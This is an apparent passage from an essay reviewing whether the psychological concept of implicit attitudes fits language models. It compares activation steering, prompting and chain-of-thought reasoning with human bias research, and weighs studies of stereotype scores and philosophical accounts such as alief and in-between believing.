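| Brain stimulation | Its effect can be temporary, and it acts at a chosen place | The current doesn't reproduce a pattern from the person's own brain activity | The stimulated area can influence the behaviour |

The comparison depends on treating steering as the counterpart of conditioning, because some psychologists trace implicit attitudes to repeated pairings of stimuli. But steering is a poor match for conditioning because it has no lasting effect on the model. Fine-tuning is closer, since it makes lasting changes to a model through repeated examples.

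Other ways of changing people's implicit attitudes don't resemble steering either. In *Implicit attitudes and moral responsibility*, Levy mentions two ways to reduce bias against women. Thinking of women one admires can help in the short term, and attending classes taught mostly by women has a longer-lasting effect. Thinking of admired women is more like prompting, and attending the classes is more like further training.

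Like steering, a drug or an electric current can temporarily change what a person does, but the change doesn't necessarily reveal a hidden attitude. A gambler who ignores a warning about the odds but bets less after taking a sedative may just be drowsy. If a current makes someone's finger twitch, it doesn't follow that they secretly wanted to move it. A steering vector could likewise produce behaviour that the model had no tendency towards beforehand.

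A closer human counterpart to activation steering would be to record someone's brain activity while they read cautious stories and while they read reckless ones, then add the difference between the recordings to their brain activity while they gamble. The studies behind theories of implicit attitudes didn't use a tool like this, so they offer little guidance on what it would mean if one worked.

The human counterpart of concept editing is hiding information, as with anonymous résumés. Levy points out that orchestras hired many more women once they auditioned players behind a screen, and the screen could have this effect without changing what the hiring committees thought of women.

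The argument also links each method to one kind of attitude, although researchers can use either method with either kind of test. In the risk-taking experiment, steering vectors built from descriptions of a person changed the models' self-reports but not their choices. If steering specifically reached implicit attitudes, it should have changed the choices more than the self-reports.

### Is written reasoning a kind of deliberation?

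The human difference between automatic and controlled responses has no obvious counterpart when a model produces a single token. The model passes every token through the same layers with the same weights, whether or not the prompt contains an instruction. An instruction changes the model's input, but it doesn't switch on a slower process.

The closest counterpart to human deliberation is the reasoning some models write before they answer. Because a model uses its own earlier text when it writes the next token, it can describe a stereotype in its reasoning and then avoid it in its answer.

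Apsel and Jones tested the effect of reasoning with the word association test, running it 50 times for each of 15 stereotypes. They expected reasoning to lower the scores. One theory holds that people acquire implicit associations by picking up which things often occur together. Earlier work had found that reasoning makes models worse at a task that depends on this kind of learning, judging whether strings of letters follow a hidden pattern. The table shows the average scores, where 0 means no overall bias.

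| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (without) and o3 (with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Bias was much lower with reasoning for OpenAI's models and Claude, but hardly changed for Gemini and Llama. The best evidence that reasoning can reduce bias comes from Claude, because Apsel and Jones switched reasoning on and off in the same model. For OpenAI they compared two different models, so another difference between the models could explain the drop. Llama had no built-in reasoning mode, so they asked it to think step by step instead. Newer models may behave differently.

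In a second experiment, Apsel and Jones used words such as "cause" and "restore". People rate both as neutral, but "cause" tends to appear near unpleasant words and "restore" near pleasant ones. The models also rated both kinds of words similarly, but in the association test they tended to match words like "cause" with unpleasant words and words like "restore" with pleasant ones. Reasoning did not reduce this tendency. Apsel and Jones infer that reasoning doesn't weaken associations in general, and suggest that it may bring in values about social groups that the models learned in training.

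This selective effect could occur in people too. According to the MODE model, people correct an automatic response only if they have both the opportunity and a motive. Reasoning gives a language model the opportunity, and training against stereotypes may supply something like a motive. But there is no such motive to avoid matching "restore" to a pleasant word, since nothing is wrong with doing so, and a person with plenty of time might well make the same match. The MODE model can explain this pattern with only one stored attitude, so the parallel doesn't support the claim that there are two.

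Reasoning doesn't always make a model fairer. Apsel and Jones cite studies in which it increased bias on some direct tests. That is hard to explain if reasoning is a controlled process that makes a model's answers match its stated egalitarian views.

A follow-up question can also lead a model to examine its answer. In *Could you be wrong*, Hills (2025) gave ChatGPT-4o a word association test, and the model assigned all seven words about home and family to Sara and all seven about work to John. When Hills asked "could you be wrong?", it replied that it had followed traditional gender stereotypes. Hills got consistent results in more than ten repetitions of the exchange, and comparable results with three other models.

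Hills demonstrated an effect without measuring its size. The exchange shows that the model could describe the stereotype, but not that its next answers would be less biased. Hills also doesn't report asking the question after a balanced answer, and the model might have doubted that answer just as readily. The model may also have recognised the stereotype only by reading its own list. An experimenter could check this by presenting the same list as someone else's work. If the model gave the same diagnosis, we would not need to suppose that it had special access to its own associations.

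Asking the model whether it could be wrong also brought out other information it had omitted. ChatGPT answered a medical question about an invented disease, but pointed out that the disease seemed fictional only after Hills asked this. It also described the "too much choice" effect, in which having more options makes people less likely to choose, without mentioning the doubts about it, although a meta-analysis of 50 experiments had found an average effect close to zero. Hills argues that a model has to write something before it can evaluate it. This explains both the missing facts and the unmentioned stereotype without assuming a hidden attitude.

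Another possibility is that people deliberate with knowledge that some models lack. *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure* (Abramski, Rossetti and Stella, 2026) compared networks of words built from about 12,000 starting words. One network linked each word to words that people or models associated with it (for "doctor", perhaps "hospital"), another to words in its definition (perhaps "medicine"), and another to words in related categories (perhaps "surgeon").

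In the human data, the networks for associations, definitions and categories had distinct structures, and gender stereotypes were strongest in the associations. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the networks for associations and categories overlapped so much that merging them lost little information. Across the models, no type of network had consistently weaker stereotypes than the others.

The human associations came from thousands of volunteers, while the definitions and categories came from WordNet, a reference database, so some of the contrast may be between ordinary people and dictionary editors. The contrast can't show that a single person has two separate stores of knowledge. The results from the two small models also may not hold for larger ones.

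### What does "implicit" mean for a model?

Researchers sometimes apply the psychological meaning of "implicit" directly to models. Lin and Li (2025), in *Implicit Bias in LLMs*, use the term for bias that is "subtle, unconscious, and automatic". A biased word pairing may be subtle, but the pairing alone doesn't show that the model produced it less consciously or more automatically than its other answers.

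The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias* describes a common view that a bias is implicit if the person is unwilling or unable to report it, but adds that recent findings have challenged this view. Under the common view, the stereotype about Sara and John would hardly count as implicit, because ChatGPT described it as soon as Hills asked.

Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, argue that for models, "implicit" describes how researchers measure an attitude, not the process behind it. Straattaal, or "street language", is a way of speaking Dutch that includes words from migrants' languages, such as "doekoe" for money. Oldenhof and colleagues tested how strongly people and models associate Straattaal with people from a migrant background.

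Oldenhof and colleagues gave 83 people an Implicit Association Test that combined Straattaal and standard Dutch words with names such as Mohamed and Thomas. They also asked them to rate how strongly they associated each way of speaking with a migrant background. Both tests showed a strong association, but the scores correlated at only 0.19. The researchers gave seven models the word association test and the same rating task, and the models' scores correlated at 0.58 when the association test didn't name the groups. They suggest that both tests of a model draw on the same learned associations, while people's responses to the two tests may come from partly different processes.

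These two correlations are not directly comparable. The one for people was calculated from single scores, and the one for models from averages over many answers, which are less noisy. The model data also include prompts that told the models to answer as someone who does or doesn't use Straattaal. Answering as a Straattaal user generally lowered the scores on both tests, which would increase the correlation however the models produced their answers.

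Oldenhof and colleagues got better evidence by giving the models' word association test to 40 more people. Each person took four versions, and in 100 of the 160 completed tests they assigned every Straattaal word to the name that suggested a migrant background and every standard Dutch word to the other name. They had probably noticed the two kinds of word and applied a rule. Such consistent answers don't prove that people deliberated, but the test doesn't prevent them from doing so. Researchers therefore can't assume that the test measures an automatic process when a model takes it, and the fifth premise depends on that assumption.

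### Four accounts of people who don't act on what they say

Philosophers have proposed several accounts of people whose behaviour conflicts with their sincere opinions, and some of these don't assume a second attitude. The debate remains open even for people. Holroyd, in *What Do We Want from a Model of Implicit Cognition?*, compares five accounts, including the four below, and finds all of them inadequate.

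In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel imagines Juliet, a philosophy professor who argues sincerely that all races are equally intelligent. Yet Black students never look bright to her, and she is more surprised when one of them makes a good comment. Schwitzgebel holds that to believe something is to have certain dispositions, and Juliet has only some of those that go with believing that all races are equally intelligent. He concludes that she is somewhere between believing it and not believing it.

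Schwitzgebel compares Juliet to his computer, which is stable except when it has recently printed something. He could tell his son, who wants to play games on a plane, that the computer is stable, and tell a friend who needs to print a dissertation that it isn't. A fuller description would specify when it is likely to crash. Similarly, once we know how Juliet responds in each situation, he sees little point in adding that she holds two contradictory beliefs. He also doesn't think she switches between two beliefs, because that doesn't explain what she believes while she is mowing the lawn and not thinking about race.

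*A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* distinguishes "deep" accounts, which identify a psychological property with something beneath the surface, from "superficial" ones, which identify it with the surface pattern itself. On a superficial account, an attitude is a pattern of responses, so a steering vector can't be the attitude, although adding one to a model's activations might change the pattern.

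Machery, in *What is an Attitude?*, treats attitudes as traits like honesty, which are broad dispositions that rest on many mental states and processes, including associations, beliefs, emotions and self-control. On this view, someone who sincerely thinks she is brave but behaves like a coward is wrong about herself, rather than explicitly brave and implicitly cowardly. Machery thinks indirect tests predict behaviour poorly because each one detects only one or a few of the states behind the trait. If ten states contribute equally to a trait and an intervention raises one of them by 1, a test that detects only that state will register the full change, but the trait will have risen by only 0.1.

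Levy adds a second kind of state, but he doesn't count it as a belief. He calls implicit attitudes "patchy endorsements" because they represent something as true but take part in only some of the inferences that beliefs do. For example, people will pay extra for clothes worn by a celebrity they like, but less if the clothes have since been washed. A simple association can't easily explain this, because people associate laundry with good things. They seem to infer that washing removes something of the celebrity.

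But in another experiment, people watched a researcher pour sugar into two bottles and then labelled the bottles themselves, one of them "not sodium cyanide, not poison". They were still reluctant to drink from a cup containing sugar from that bottle. Levy takes this as a sign that the state behind their reluctance isn't affected by the word "not", whereas a belief normally would be.

Gendler (2008), in *Alief and Belief*, also uses the sugar experiment, but attributes the reluctance to a state she calls "alief". Visitors to a glass walkway high above the Grand Canyon believe it is safe, or they wouldn't step onto it, but some still cling to the side. Gendler says they also have an alief, part of which she renders as "Not a safe place to be! Get off!!" A typical alief links a representation, a feeling and a readiness to act, and the way a situation appears can activate it whatever the person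 believes.

Schwitzgebel replies that Gendler separates habit from reason too sharply. When he starts parking in a new place, his habitual route from the office changes, sometimes at once, so habits can respond to evidence. Stated opinions can also resist evidence when they matter to how people see themselves.

Alief is also hard to apply to a language model because Gendler describes it as a state in the brain of a conscious subject. She allows that some aliefs may lack an obvious feeling or readiness to move, but if we also drop the requirement of consciousness, saying that a model has an alief means little more than saying it has learned associations.

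The table applies the four accounts to a model that stays biased when instructed to be fair but becomes fairer when steered. The philosophers were writing about people, so these predictions extend their accounts to language models.

| Account | Why steering worked and the instruction failed | What further tests should show |
|---|---|---|
| In-between believing | The vector changed more of the responses that make up fairness | Fairness that varies with the situation, without a neat division between what the model says and what it does |
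| Attitudes as traits | The vector changed a component that the test depended on, and the instruction did not | Large effects on tests that depend on this component and smaller effects on behaviour in general |
| Patchy endorsements | The state behind the bias did not respond to instructions of that form | Success with other wordings, such as "consider only qualifications" in place of "do not consider race" |
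| Alief | The instruction changed what the model endorses, while the vector changed its associations | Similar bias wherever the same cue appears, whatever the instruction |

The results so far fit the alief account poorly. If signs of race activated the same alief everywhere, they should have pushed models in the same direction in the hiring and word association tests, but they didn't. A defender could reply that applicants' names and the word "black" are different cues. The account would then need a separate alief for each cue, so it would predict much less.

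Blindness to negation doesn't explain the hiring results well either. Mistral's racial gap was smallest under the two-way ban, which specified what must not influence the model's decision. Levy's account allows for other gaps in what an implicit attitude responds to, so this result counts only against the simplest version. Levy also expects implicit attitudes to matter most when the reasons for two options are about equally strong. But finding more bias with borderline applicants wouldn't support his account over the others, because any fixed change in log-odds has its largest effect on probabilities near 50%.

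The trait account fits the risk-taking experiment better. Vectors built from a model's own choices had a large effect in one game and almost none in the other, which is what we would expect if the vectors changed a component that only one game depended on. In-between believing also fits this result, but it would fit almost any uneven pattern, so the result gives it little support as an explanation. Schwitzgebel offers it mainly as a better way to describe such cases. For a model, that would mean reporting which prompts, vectors and tasks produce fair responses, without deciding whether the model is really biased.

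An experimenter could test the trait account against the alief account by applying one steering vector in many tasks that share a cue, such as an applicant's name. If the vector changes an alief that the name activates, bias should fall in all the tasks. If it changes one component of a trait, bias should fall mainly in the tasks that depend on that component.
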